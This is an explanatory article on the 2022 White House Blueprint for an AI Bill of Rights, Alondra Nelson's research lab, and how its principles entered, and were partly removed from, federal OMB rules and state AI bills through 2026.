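# Alondra Nelson's Lab and the Legacy of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

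## The Blueprint, its five principles and Nelson's lab

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a 73-page white paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. It sets out five protections that people in the United States should have when automated systems affect their lives. It is not a law, and no court can enforce it. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who was then OSTP's deputy director for science and society, led the work. She now directs the Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab, a research group at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton, New Jersey.

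### From an opinion article to a white paper

The idea first appeared in WIRED on 8 October 2021, in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, which Nelson wrote with Eric Lander, the geneticist who then directed OSTP. Lander and Nelson (2021) argued that Americans had adopted the first ten amendments to the US Constitution to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and now needed something similar to guard against powerful technologies. They listed four candidates: a right to know when and how AI influences a decision about one's civil rights, freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited, freedom from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance, and a right to meaningful recourse when an algorithm does harm. To enforce these rights, they suggested that the federal government could refuse to buy products that failed to respect them, require its contractors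 to respect them, or adopt new laws and regulations.

OSTP then held a year of consultations. It co-hosted six panels, on subjects from criminal justice to health care, and met privately with companies and campaign groups. Its formal request for information covered only biometrics, meaning technologies that identify people or infer things about them from their faces, voices or movements. It drew 130 responses, from civil liberties groups, police chiefs and sellers of facial recognition, and two listening sessions on the same subject drew about 300 people. In the statement accompanying the release, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer reported that nearly everyone who spoke up wanted clear federal guidelines, though people who respond to such requests usually want them.

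In *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an interview with Hendrix (2022), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on the text during 15 months as an OSTP adviser, recalled that some people in government complained early on that the drafters were too negative about technology. Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, defended the tone in the same interview, saying that the first Trump administration had issued two significant executive orders on AI without dealing broadly with civil liberties and algorithmic harm.

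Nelson's post changed twice before the Blueprint's release. Lander resigned in February 2022, after news reports that he had verbally abused staff, and Nelson then led the office on an acting basis, according to the American Institute of Physics. That September, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)'s *Statement of Dr. Alondra Nelson on the Confirmation of Dr. Arati Prabhakar* (2022) listed her formal title as deputy director "performing the duties of Director". She performed those duties until 3 October 2022. OSTP released the Blueprint the next day, and Nelson signed the release as deputy director.

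### Which systems the Blueprint covers

The Blueprint applies to automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services.

OSTP defines "automated system" broadly, as any software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, help with decisions, inform policy, collect data or otherwise interact with people. It excludes only passive infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage, so even a landlord's spreadsheet meets the definition. The condition about effects narrows the scope to three areas: civil rights, civil liberties and privacy (voting, free speech, freedom from unlawful surveillance); equal opportunities (education, housing, credit, employment); and critical resources or services (health care, financial services, government benefits). The Blueprint therefore covers the spreadsheet if the landlord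 uses it to rank applicants, but not if it only holds the dates of boiler inspections.

Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the drafters chose "automated systems" because what counted as AI in October 2022 might change by November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. A test based on a system's consequences doesn't go out of date when the technology does. But its scope is vague, because OSTP doesn't say how large an effect must be to count as meaningful, and the word "potential" brings in systems that have not yet harmed anyone. OSTP compensates for this mainly with a general rule that safeguards should match the extent and nature of the possible harm.

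### The five principles

In Venkatasubramanian's plain summary of the principles, technology should work, not discriminate, not collect data without good reason, be accountable and visible, and have human backup for when it fails. The full version is far more demanding, with a technical companion that takes up most of the document and gives the reasons for each principle, a list of expectations for developers and deployers, and examples of laws or companies that already do something similar.

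Under *safe and effective systems*, OSTP wants developers to consult the people a system will affect, preferably early, and then test it in conditions as close as possible to real use. Before launch and for as long as it runs, the system should perform at least as well as whatever it would replace, including human staff. Someone senior enough to order a withdrawal should be responsible for it, outside evaluators should have access, and testing should be able to lead to a decision not to launch. The Blueprint's examples of harm include a proprietary model that hundreds of hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer had claimed and that its false alarms caused "alert fatigue".

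Under *Protection from algorithmic discrimination*, OSTP defines such discrimination as occurring when an automated system contributes to unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavour people because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic. A gap between groups is therefore not enough to show discrimination, but a deployer who finds one and keeps the system running should document both the gap and the justification. OSTP also asks developers to assess equity at the design stage and to look for proxies, which are attributes (such as a postcode) that correlate closely with a demographic trait. Developers should remove a proxy or at least limit its weight, measure results by group before and after launch, and compare several models to find the one with the least adverse impact.

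A health care case shows why the checks have to go beyond the input data. A widely used algorithm predicted patients' future medical needs from the cost of their past care. Black patients, who generally have less access to care, had cost less than white patients with similar illnesses, so the algorithm rated them as needing less care. The bias came from the choice of what to predict, and researchers showed that they could reduce it by predicting something else, such as active chronic conditions.

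*Data privacy* begins from the view that terms of service do not protect anyone. OSTP instead wants collectors to gather only what a specific purpose strictly requires, protect it by default, and delete it as soon as possible. Consent should cover a named use, a set period and particular recipients, and it should lapse when any of these changes. Withdrawal of consent should extend to machine learning models that a company derived from the data, which is difficult because a trained model does not store each person's record separately. Data on health, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance gets extra protection, including ethical review and a ban on selling it. Employers and schools should not use continuous surveillance. In an everyday example of the harm this principle addresses, breathing machines for sleep apnoea sent usage data to patients' insurers, who could then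 deny coverage for the device. The patients did not know that anyone but their doctor would see the data.

For *notice and explanation*, a deployer should tell people in plain language that a system is in use, who designed each part of it and who is using it. The deployer should explain the outcome with the decision or soon after, and suit the explanation to its purpose, since someone who wants to appeal needs different information from someone who is merely curious. OSTP is strictest about high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, where it wants only fully transparent models, whose whole behaviour an expert can explain in advance, and does not accept an interpretation constructed after the decision. Most large neural networks would not meet this standard. The Blueprint gives the example of an older client with disabilities who lost home care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance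 programme for people on low incomes. The client's lawyer could not find out why until a witness in court mentioned that the state had adopted a new eligibility algorithm.

*Human alternatives, consideration and fallback* contains two separate protections. People should be able to opt out in favour of a human "where appropriate", which OSTP ties to reasonable expectations in the context. And when a system fails or someone contests its output, a person should review the case promptly, or immediately where delay itself would cause harm, as with voting or withheld wages. The reviewer also needs the authority to override the system. A reversal should pass through every component of the system and undo the consequences of the earlier decision, and staff should be trained against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Human review can be ineffective without these measures. One hospital's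 software mixed up a woman's medication history with her dog's, and she could not get pain medication. Even after she tracked down the error herself, the doctors were afraid to override the system.

### A bill of rights without rights

Despite its title, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights creates no enforceable rights. According to the legal disclaimer on its second page, it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy".

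Credit shows how a legal right differs from a principle. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender who turns a consumer down must, in certain circumstances, send a notice, and the consumer has a legal right to hold the lender to that duty. The Blueprint's notice principle extends the same idea to schools, employers, landlords and benefits offices, but an applicant who gets no explanation cannot rely on the Blueprint in court. A technical standard, such as the federal accessibility rules for software and websites, specifies what a product has to do in enough detail for an inspector to check.

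The technical companion is more detailed than a set of principles but less detailed than a standard. It lists the measures a disparity test should include, among them performance by demographic group and calibration (whether predicted risks match actual outcomes), but does not specify how large a disparity is too large. OSTP left such thresholds to later sector-specific standards and acknowledged that some of the protections would need new laws.

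Nelson and her colleagues expected project managers to use the Blueprint as a checklist, parents to use it as a set of questions for school administrators, and workers to use it to argue for better conditions. Lander and Nelson had raised the idea of using federal purchasing power in 2021, and it returned later in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and in guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). People have disagreed from the start about whether a nonbinding document can achieve much by itself.

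### Police, defence and intelligence

Under the same disclaimer, the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement, national security and intelligence work. Police may withhold or adjust notice to protect their sources and methods. The companion similarly allows consultation on police systems to be confidential and reports to be kept from the public for security reasons.

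Critics charge that this exempts some of the most dangerous uses, where an error can lead to a wrongful arrest or a death. The document hardly mentions military AI among the harms it describes. Some critics add that companies study government white papers for hints about what agencies will fund, and that a loophole gives them such a hint.

The Blueprint's contents give the charge some support on policing. One of its examples is an algorithm that kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already visited regularly, even where crime was not highest, because it reused data from past arrests and its own predictions. Another is a system that put people on a watch list with no explanation. OSTP lists predictive policing, real-time facial recognition and automated licence plate readers among the systems the Blueprint should cover, yet police may set aside the notice that would tell a suspect such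 a tool was used. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the concerns about investigative technology were well known and that there was "very little governance" around it, partly because so much of it is used before a case reaches court.

OSTP replies that agencies are still answerable to courts, to privacy and civil liberties oversight, and to existing policies such as Executive Order 13960, a Trump order of December 2020 with nine principles for AI in government. An agency that cannot publish a report should give the information to oversight bodies. OSTP says national security and defence need "alternative, compatible safeguards", and cites the ethical principles of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as such safeguards.

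This answer works better for the police than for the military, because Executive Order 13960 does not cover national security or defence. Apart from general oversight, the safeguards there are mostly principles that the agencies adopted for themselves. But the Blueprint imposes no duties, so it cannot release anyone from one. Its exemptions begin to matter in practice when someone turns its principles into binding rules and copies the exemptions too.

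### The lab in Princeton

Nelson, who had been on the faculty of the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) since 2019, left the White House in 2023. The IAS profile *Alondra Nelson* names her as the lab's founding director. The lab studies new science and technology where they meet "the frustration and fulfillment of civil, political, and social rights". Its current projects cover the economics and politics of the AI industry, how a democracy should govern scientific research, and the cumulative effects of many algorithmic systems. An earlier IAS description of the lab included genomics, space exploration and public health as well as AI. That range fits Nelson's earlier scholarship, which includes books on the Black Panther Party's fight against medical discrimination and on race and genetics.

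The Institute for Advanced Study's (IAS) *ST&SV Lab* page lists nine funders besides IAS itself: the Alfred P. Sloan, Doris Duke, Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kavli, Rita Allen and Surdna foundations, and Omidyar Network. None is an AI company or government agency. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, both previously at OSTP, are listed with Nelson as members of the IAS *AI Policy and Governance Working Group*.

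## Rights-impacting AI: how the principles entered federal rules and what was removed

### The first year

For a year after its release, no binding rule backed the Blueprint, so it could influence federal agencies only by persuasion. In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) of Virginia Commonwealth University looked for signs of such influence. Beginning in October 2023, they searched the public records of all 15 executive departments for mentions of the Blueprint by name and for work since October 2022 that fitted at least one of its principles.

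The Departments of Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs named the Blueprint. Twelve departments, including these five, did work consistent with it. The count of twelve is uncertain because a footnote lists only Interior and Transportation as exceptions, which would leave thirteen of the fifteen departments.

Much of the departments' work that fitted the Blueprint also stemmed from earlier policy. The Department of Health and Human Services published its AI strategy in January 2021, partly in response to Executive Order 13960, which Trump had signed in December 2020. Treasury appointed a Responsible AI Official in December 2022 under its plan for complying with the same order. ChatGPT's release a few weeks earlier had given every department another reason to act. Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint had a "limited to non-existent impact" across the departments.

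That is more than their method can support, as they partly admit. Officials who follow advisory guidance have no reason to cite it, so a search for citations will miss some of its influence. The researchers did not do the extensive interviews they thought a fuller study would need, and they left independent agencies, companies and the wider public for later work. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the Blueprint left few traces in the departments' published papers in its first year. They also treated President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as one of several documents that drew attention away from the Blueprint, but it was the main route by which the principles reached binding rules.

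### What Executive Order 14110 took from the Blueprint

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In section 2(d), on equity and civil rights, he cited the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as important steps already taken, but these citations had no particular effect.

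Section 10.1(b)(iv) had consequences. There Biden told the director of OMB to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the NIST framework:

- consulting the public;
- assessing the quality of data;
- assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination;
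- giving notice that AI is in use;
- monitoring and evaluating AI after deployment;
- offering human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions.

Four of the five principles are easy to recognise in this list. Data privacy is missing, because the list covers the quality of data but not how much of it an agency collects. Biden dealt with privacy in a separate section of the order, mostly by asking for reviews, guidelines and research. He also left out the Blueprint's provision for people to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human.

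### Which uses count as rights-impacting

On 28 March 2024, OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), turned the instruction into rules in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). It defines AI as rights-impacting when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or entity that has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect in one of three areas: civil rights, equal opportunities, and critical government resources or services. The Blueprint lists the same areas in the same order but does not limit the third to government. A second category, safety-impacting AI, covers threats to life, the environment, critical infrastructure and strategic assets.

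The definition of rights-impacting AI narrowed between the November 2023 draft and the final text. The Center for American Progress (2023), a left-leaning think tank, quoted the draft in its comments. Under that version, an output only had to serve as "a basis" for a decision, and effects on a whole community counted. OMB's reply to the public, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), reported complaints that the draft definitions included innocuous uses.

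OMB also declined to cover every automated decision system, saying that some do not use AI. Young excluded software that only follows rules written by people, though the Blueprint covers it. Both a formula written by civil servants and a machine-learning model can cut off someone's home care, but M-24-10 required agencies to apply the safeguards only to the model.

To make the definition easier to apply, Young listed 14 groups of uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting, among them tenant screening, emotion detection and decisions about asylum. The list includes many police tools, such as crime forecasting, facial recognition and licence plate readers. She therefore went further on federal policing than the Blueprint, whose disclaimer left law enforcement unconstrained. But M-24-10 did not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies were exempt from its practices.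 Some commenters feared that agencies would use the national security exemption to shield immigration and police tools. OMB answered that Biden's order required the exemption and that federal law limits which systems qualify.

### The 2024 practices against the five principles

Young set nine minimum practices for both categories of AI and six more for rights-impacting AI.

OMB's rules kept nearly all of the Blueprint's *safe and effective systems* principle. Before using a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in conditions close to real use, and have officials who had not helped develop it review the results. Afterwards, the agency had to monitor the system and repeat the human review at least once a year. It could not use the AI if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. For rights-impacting uses, it also had to consult affected communities,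 though OMB said that negative feedback alone did not oblige an agency to stop.

To prevent algorithmic discrimination, agencies had to look for proxies for protected traits and check whether the system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. They had to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination, harmful bias or decreased equity. If they could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination, they had to stop using the AI for decisions. Neither Young nor the Blueprint gave a figure for how large a disparity was too large.

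*Data privacy* hardly entered the rules. The Center for American Progress had asked for a requirement to collect only strictly necessary data, but the final practices don't include one. Young left privacy to existing law and policy.

M-24-10 adopted the notice part of the Blueprint's *notice and explanation* principle more fully than the explanation part. The Center had objected that the draft let agencies treat an entry in a public inventory of AI uses as notice, which would reach only people who knew to search a spreadsheet. The final version required agencies to give timely notice to people who interact with an AI-based service and are likely to be affected by it, and to notify individuals when AI led to an adverse decision about them. On explanations, Young only told agencies to meet obligations they already had, and added that exact explanations may not be technically feasible. M-24-10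 does not include the Blueprint's demand for fully transparent models in high-stakes settings.

Under *human alternatives*, a person could contest the AI's effects before a human "where practicable". Young also restored the opt-out that Biden had left off his list. The opt-out did not apply to AI used solely for fraud detection, cybersecurity or criminal investigation, and an agency could waive it if a human alternative would be less fair or impose undue hardship.

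Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, four months longer than in the draft. They could ask OMB for up to one more year. The practices did not apply when an agency was only evaluating a product it might buy, or running controlled tests to meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a practice for one system, after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary.

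M-24-10 created no rights that the public could enforce. OMB turned down requests to tie agency budgets to compliance. A companion memorandum, M-24-18, covered how agencies buy AI.

### Judging uses instead of systems

Federal reviews of technology usually start with the system being reviewed. For example, an agency must assess privacy before it develops or buys information technology that handles personal data. Under M-24-10, agencies instead assessed each use of AI. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) consider this change underappreciated. They argue that harm depends on the staff who use a tool, the procedures around it and the people it affects, which inspecting the model alone would not reveal.

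In its reply to commenters, OMB gave the example of a program that summarises text. The program needs one kind of test if staff use it on news articles and a very different kind if they use it on applications for veterans' benefits. OMB refused to check AI through FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services, because that approval cannot show whether a tool suits a particular task.

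Mulligan and Bamberger also warn, citing the legal scholars Julie Cohen and Ari Waldman, that impact assessments can turn into box-ticking or make harmful conduct look procedurally proper. Mulligan was close to the policy, having served as principal deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP in 2023 and 2024. She and Bamberger base their argument on what the rules required of agencies and do not measure whether people fared better. The 2025 memorandum keeps the focus on uses, so that part of the approach outlasted the administration Mulligan served.

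### The reversal of 2025

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which required OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of American dominance in AI, as the law firm Akin Gump recounts in *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). M-24-10 remained in force after the revocation because OMB had also based it on two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. It lasted until 3 April 2025, so its practices were compulsory for about four months.

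The new OMB director, Russell Vought, replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). A second memorandum, M-25-22, replaced the purchasing rules and favours American-made AI. In the announcement, Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025).

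Vought merged the two earlier categories into one, high-impact AI. The test is still whether an output serves as a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, and the Blueprint's three areas still come first in the list of what those effects may concern. But the list no longer includes the phrase "equal opportunities" or the word "equitable" before "access". Vought also reduced the fifteen practices to seven, partly by combining several.

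| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Independent review | Required | Required, within the impact assessment |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required | No specific duty |
| Public involvement | Agencies consult affected communities | Agencies accept feedback, where appropriate |
| Telling people that AI led to an adverse decision | Required | No duty |
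| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opt-out in favour of a human | Where practicable, with exceptions | No duty, except in some pilots |

Vought requires agencies to describe any data on protected groups, where applicable, and any plans to mitigate unlawful discrimination, and to watch for possible violations of civil rights law. Agencies no longer have to look for proxies for protected characteristics. In listing the ways AI creates risk, Young included outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect", while Vought includes outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The Blueprint's example of a health algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs because it predicted costs plainly fits Young's wording. It is harder to fit under Vought's, because the harm came through the patients' spending rather than directly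 through their race.

Vought also made it easier to avoid the practices. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should offer participants notice and a choice "when possible". Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide, after a documented risk assessment, that a listed use did not meet the definition. Now another official may decide this and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The list of presumed uses no longer includes emotion detection, school discipline or child custody, though the general definition may still cover them. Young had already allowed waivers on the same grounds as Vought, although the National Law Review counts them among the key differences in the 2025 memoranda.

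Vought gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the seven practices. Agencies must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply, unless a waiver applies. They supply the evidence of compliance themselves, through inventories of their AI uses, published summaries of waivers and reports to OMB. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists found elements similar to the Biden guidance in M-25-21 but called the new model more flexible and agency-driven. That flexibility makes compliance hard to judge from outside, because an agency that offers no appeal can say that an appeal was not appropriate.

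### A suspicious benefit claim

Suppose an agency uses a machine-learning model to score benefit claims for likely fraud. The model flags a woman's claim, and the agency stops her payments.

By the Blueprint's standards, the agency should tell her that it uses such a model and explain the flag in a way that helps her appeal. A person with the authority to override the model should review her case promptly. The agency should also have tested the model for unequal error rates before launch. Whether she could have opted out depends on what people reasonably expect in that context. She cannot enforce any of this, and if the agency treats the matter as law enforcement, it may withhold notice to protect its methods.

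Under M-24-10, agencies had to presume that AI used to detect fraud in government services was rights-impacting. They had to check the model for disparities and tell people when AI had led to a decision about them. The notice had to include contact information for the agency and explain any right to appeal. Agencies could delay the notice during an active criminal investigation. They had to offer human reconsideration where practicable, but they did not have to offer an opt-out if the model's only purpose was to detect fraud. They also did not have to explain the decision unless another law required it.

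Fraud detection is still on Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses. Under M-25-21, an agency that uses a model to flag benefits claims must test and monitor the model and, when appropriate, give claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal. It does not have to tell them that a model flagged their claims. Constitutional due process or a benefits statute may still entitle claimants to notice that their payments have stopped, but an appeal is less useful if they don't know that the evidence against them is a model's score.

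She could fall outside both memoranda if a caseworker looks at each flagged claim before deciding, because the agency can then argue that the caseworker's judgement, not the score, is the principal basis for the decision. That may be untrue in practice, since people tend to defer to machines. Neither memorandum would protect her if the tool applied only fixed rules, such as flagging every claim that shares a bank account with another.

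### How much of this came from the Blueprint

In his 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence, Biden described practices as "derived from" both the Blueprint and the NIST framework, but he did not say which practice came from which document. This wording is the best evidence that the Blueprint shaped federal rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* also describes the order as building on both.

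When commenters asked for outright bans on some uses of AI, OMB replied that M-24-10 elaborated on the principles of Executive Order 13960, which predates the Blueprint. That order called for government AI to be accurate, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable, according to Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government*. Testing and monitoring could therefore have entered the 2024 rules without the Blueprint.

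The Center for American Progress told OMB that the draft put the Blueprint's principles into effect. Its comparison of the two documents is useful, particularly on the gaps in privacy and notice, but the Center was not neutral. It had campaigned for rules centred on the Blueprint, and it thanked Nelson for contributing to the comments in *CAP Highlights Strengths and Needed Clarifications in Comments to OMB AI Guidance*.

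The textual evidence of the Blueprint's influence is strongest for the three-part definition of an effect on rights and for the opt-out. The definition follows the Blueprint's scope so closely that coincidence is unlikely, and the opt-out appears in neither Biden's list nor the principles of Executive Order 13960. Vought kept most of the definition but dropped the opt-out as a general duty.

Vought's memorandum does not mention the Blueprint and refers agencies to Executive Orders 13960 and 14179 for principles. The AI in Government Act required OMB to issue guidance of this kind, and Vought's staff had M-24-10 as a model. The Blueprint's three areas probably survived because they were already in that text, which his office revised. This is a form of influence, but it does not show that the new administration accepted the argument for those areas.

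## Nelson's argument that the Blueprint still shapes policy

### From a foundation to civic architecture

When OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024, Nelson took it as proof that the Blueprint had worked. In *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*, a press statement from the Center for American Progress, where she was then a senior fellow, she said that the Biden administration had turned the Blueprint "into a foundation". She also ranked the US government's AI rules among the most thoughtful and comprehensive in the world, though M-24-10 bound only federal agencies.

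By March 2025, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110. That month, in *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*, Hendrix (2025) asked Nelson how a later administration could unwind the Trump administration's data practices and contracts. She expected some of them to persist, but the speed of the changes had also taught her that "resets can happen". That October, she spoke on a panel at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights. According to Yoder's account for the center, Nelson compared policy to a pendulum and said that attention to AI's harms had declined but would return.

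Nelson has since gone further than those predictions that the Blueprint's ideas would come back, claiming that they never stopped having an effect. In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), an Oxford podcast, she said that schools use the document in their curricula and that it is the subject of a Harvard Business School case study. She called it "civic infrastructure". For instance, a patient who wants a doctor's appointment and can only reach a chatbot can look at the Blueprint and see that it isn't unreasonable to expect a person. Elsewhere she calls the Blueprint civic architecture, meaning a shared structure that lets the public take part in AI policy. "A civic grammar for AI rights", her 2026 essay in the journal *Science*, describes it as diffuse, informal infrastructure.

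Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The language of rights lets people without technical training name what they are owed.
2. The five principles are portable, so a legislature or a school can adopt them without ever contacting the people who wrote them.
3. Others have in fact adopted them.
4. The repeal of federal rules in Washington therefore did not end the Blueprint's influence.

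Nelson supports the first premise mainly by describing how her team wrote the document. Her staff kept two hours free every Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including rabbis and high school students, and they wrote the text for the public rather than for other policy specialists. This makes it plausible that ordinary people can use the Blueprint, but it doesn't show how many do. Nelson also offers no survey of whether people who know about the Blueprint expect more from a landlord or an insurer than people who don't.

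The second premise is easier to accept, but it makes the third harder to prove. If a legislator can copy the principles without calling anyone, there may be no record of it. Alondra Nelson also told Nelson and Green that the principles contained nothing that people in AI policy hadn't said before, and that what mattered was that the White House was saying it. So a later bill that resembles the Blueprint may have drawn on it or on the discussions that produced it.

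### The name, the content and the duty

A bill can use the Blueprint's name, adopt its content, and, once it becomes law, impose an enforceable duty, which the Blueprint never did. Nelson tends to count all three as influence.

The name is the weakest evidence that the Blueprint still shapes policy. In 99% Invisible's *Constitution Breakdown #9*, a podcast episode from spring 2026, Nelson said she had borrowed the format herself. The Obama administration had published a Patient's Bill of Rights alongside its health care law, and consumer advocates had used the phrase before that. Any American politician who wants to sound protective about a new technology can use the same words.

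In late 2025, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI Bill of Rights that shares the Blueprint's name but only some of its content. Nelson told 99% Invisible that it contained all five of the Blueprint's principles along with much else, including provisions on deepfakes, child sexual abuse imagery and health insurers' use of algorithms. Her count is generous, because the bill as filed, SB 482, overlaps with the Blueprint on notice and privacy but has no general protection from algorithmic discrimination, the principle that most divides the two parties. The bill is mostly about parents' control over their children's use of AI, disclosure that a chatbot is not a person, and the misuse of people's names and likenesses.

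Her argument is stronger for New York. Legislators there introduced two bills, A8129 in the Assembly and S8209 in the Senate, that would have enacted a "New York artificial intelligence bill of rights" with all five of the Blueprint's principles. The shared title and principles, so soon after the White House published the Blueprint, are almost certainly not a coincidence. The bills never became law, so they created no legal duties.

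The Blueprint may have had a similar influence in the Philippines. Ferrer and Tupaz (2026), in *From principles to practice*, a Manila Bulletin article, describe House Bills 2827 and 3195 as listing five fundamental rights that every Filipino should enjoy. The number of rights and the language of an AI bill of rights both suggest borrowing from the Blueprint, but the bills are evidence of this only to the extent that the rights themselves match. The rights will also remain promises until the Philippine Congress passes them.

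Nelson's other favourite example is Oklahoma, which matters to her because it is a Republican state. By her account, a bill there contained the five principles and a few more, some of them stronger than OSTP's. The bill failed, so it gave Oklahomans no new rights, but she took some comfort from it as a sign that people who agree on little else agree that some uses of AI are wrong. It is evidence of the principles' appeal, and perhaps of their portability.

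In a September 2025 report of a talk Nelson gave at Northwestern University, SES Eşitlik, Adalet, Kadın Platformu, a Turkish website on equality and women's rights, made the broader claim that the Blueprint had already shaped legislation in Connecticut, California, Washington and Oklahoma. The report names no bills and does not explain how the Blueprint shaped them, so it adds little beyond the Oklahoma case. Claims about influence abroad are often just as vague. When Hendrix introduced Nelson at an event in October 2026, he called the Blueprint "incredibly influential on AI policy around the world" (Hendrix and Tucker, 2026, *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*). His impression carries some weight because he had covered the Blueprint's release and the debates that followed, but he gave no examples.

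### What a count of bills can show

Examples chosen by the Blueprint's main author can't settle how far it spread. The 1,804 bills analysed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University are a much better basis for judging this. With that many bills, researchers can measure how common a provision is, whether it becomes more common after October 2022, and how similar the bills' wording is.

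A count of matching bills can't show by itself where the wording came from. The drafters of two similar bills may both have copied the Blueprint, one may have copied the other, or both may have used an older source. European data protection law gave people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions years before OSTP published the Blueprint, and American credit law has long required lenders to give reasons for a refusal. A count also includes bills that die in committee alongside those that pass, unless the analyst separates them. To establish borrowing, a researcher would need a drafter's testimony, the drafting records, or a distinctive phrase that appears in the Blueprint first.

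Colorado's 2024 AI Act defines algorithmic discrimination much as OSTP did in the Blueprint. OSTP's definition was "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of a protected trait, and Colorado's is "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours them on similar grounds. The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, though it may have reached Colorado through another state's bill. The one important change, from "unjustified" to "unlawful", makes the definition narrower and easier for a court to apply.

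The Act also turned several of the Blueprint's expectations into duties, and it came closer than any other state law to enacting the Blueprint's approach for private companies. It required developers and deployers to protect consumers from foreseeable risks, including algorithmic discrimination, in employment, education, housing, insurance, lending and health care. A company that used AI to make an adverse decision had to give reasons and, where technically feasible, offer an appeal to a human. Nelson (2025) cites the Act as an example of states setting real limits on AI in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, an essay for the National Academy of Engineering's magazine The Bridge.

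The legislature first postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 and then replaced the Act the same year, so the original duties could have applied for a few months at most. This Act and M-24-10, the two strongest cases of an enforceable duty that resembled the Blueprint, were both short-lived, and neither used the Blueprint's name. The bills that did use it, in New York and Oklahoma, never passed.

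Laws can also adopt weaker versions of the Blueprint's principles. Nelson told 99% Invisible that Texas's law on discriminatory AI covers only intentional discrimination, so a regulator there would have to show intent. The Blueprint also covers unjustified impacts that nobody intended. Texas therefore has a law against AI discrimination, but it leaves out the most useful part of the Blueprint's second principle.

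On this evidence, Nelson's third premise is true of the name and the content but much less true of duties. Her conclusion follows if "influence" means that legislators still borrow the Blueprint's ideas, but not if it means that people now have protections they can enforce.

### Preemption

The states are where enforceable duties are still possible, so federal preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) is the most direct threat to what remains of the Blueprint's programme. In December 2025 President Trump announced on Truth Social that he would issue a "One Rule" executive order on AI, and complained about "50 States, many of them bad actors". In her Science essay *The mirage of AI deregulation*, Nelson (2026) describes the policy as federal preemption of state authority, presented as the removal of bureaucratic obstacles. A week later, on Data & Society's panel *One Year Later*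 (2026), she recalled that the administration had already tried and failed to include preemption in its 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill.

A president can use an executive order to press for preemption, but the order alone can't preempt state law. Elizabeth Joh, co-host of 99% Invisible's series on the Constitution, explained that the power to preempt comes from the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law, and that Congress passes federal laws. Trump's order called on Congress to act, but Congress had not done so by spring 2026. If Congress does pass an AI law, it can specify which state laws give way. If it doesn't, courts have to decide whether a company can obey both sets of rules and whether the state's rule obstructs the federal one. A federal law could therefore override parts of a state's AI act without mentioning it.

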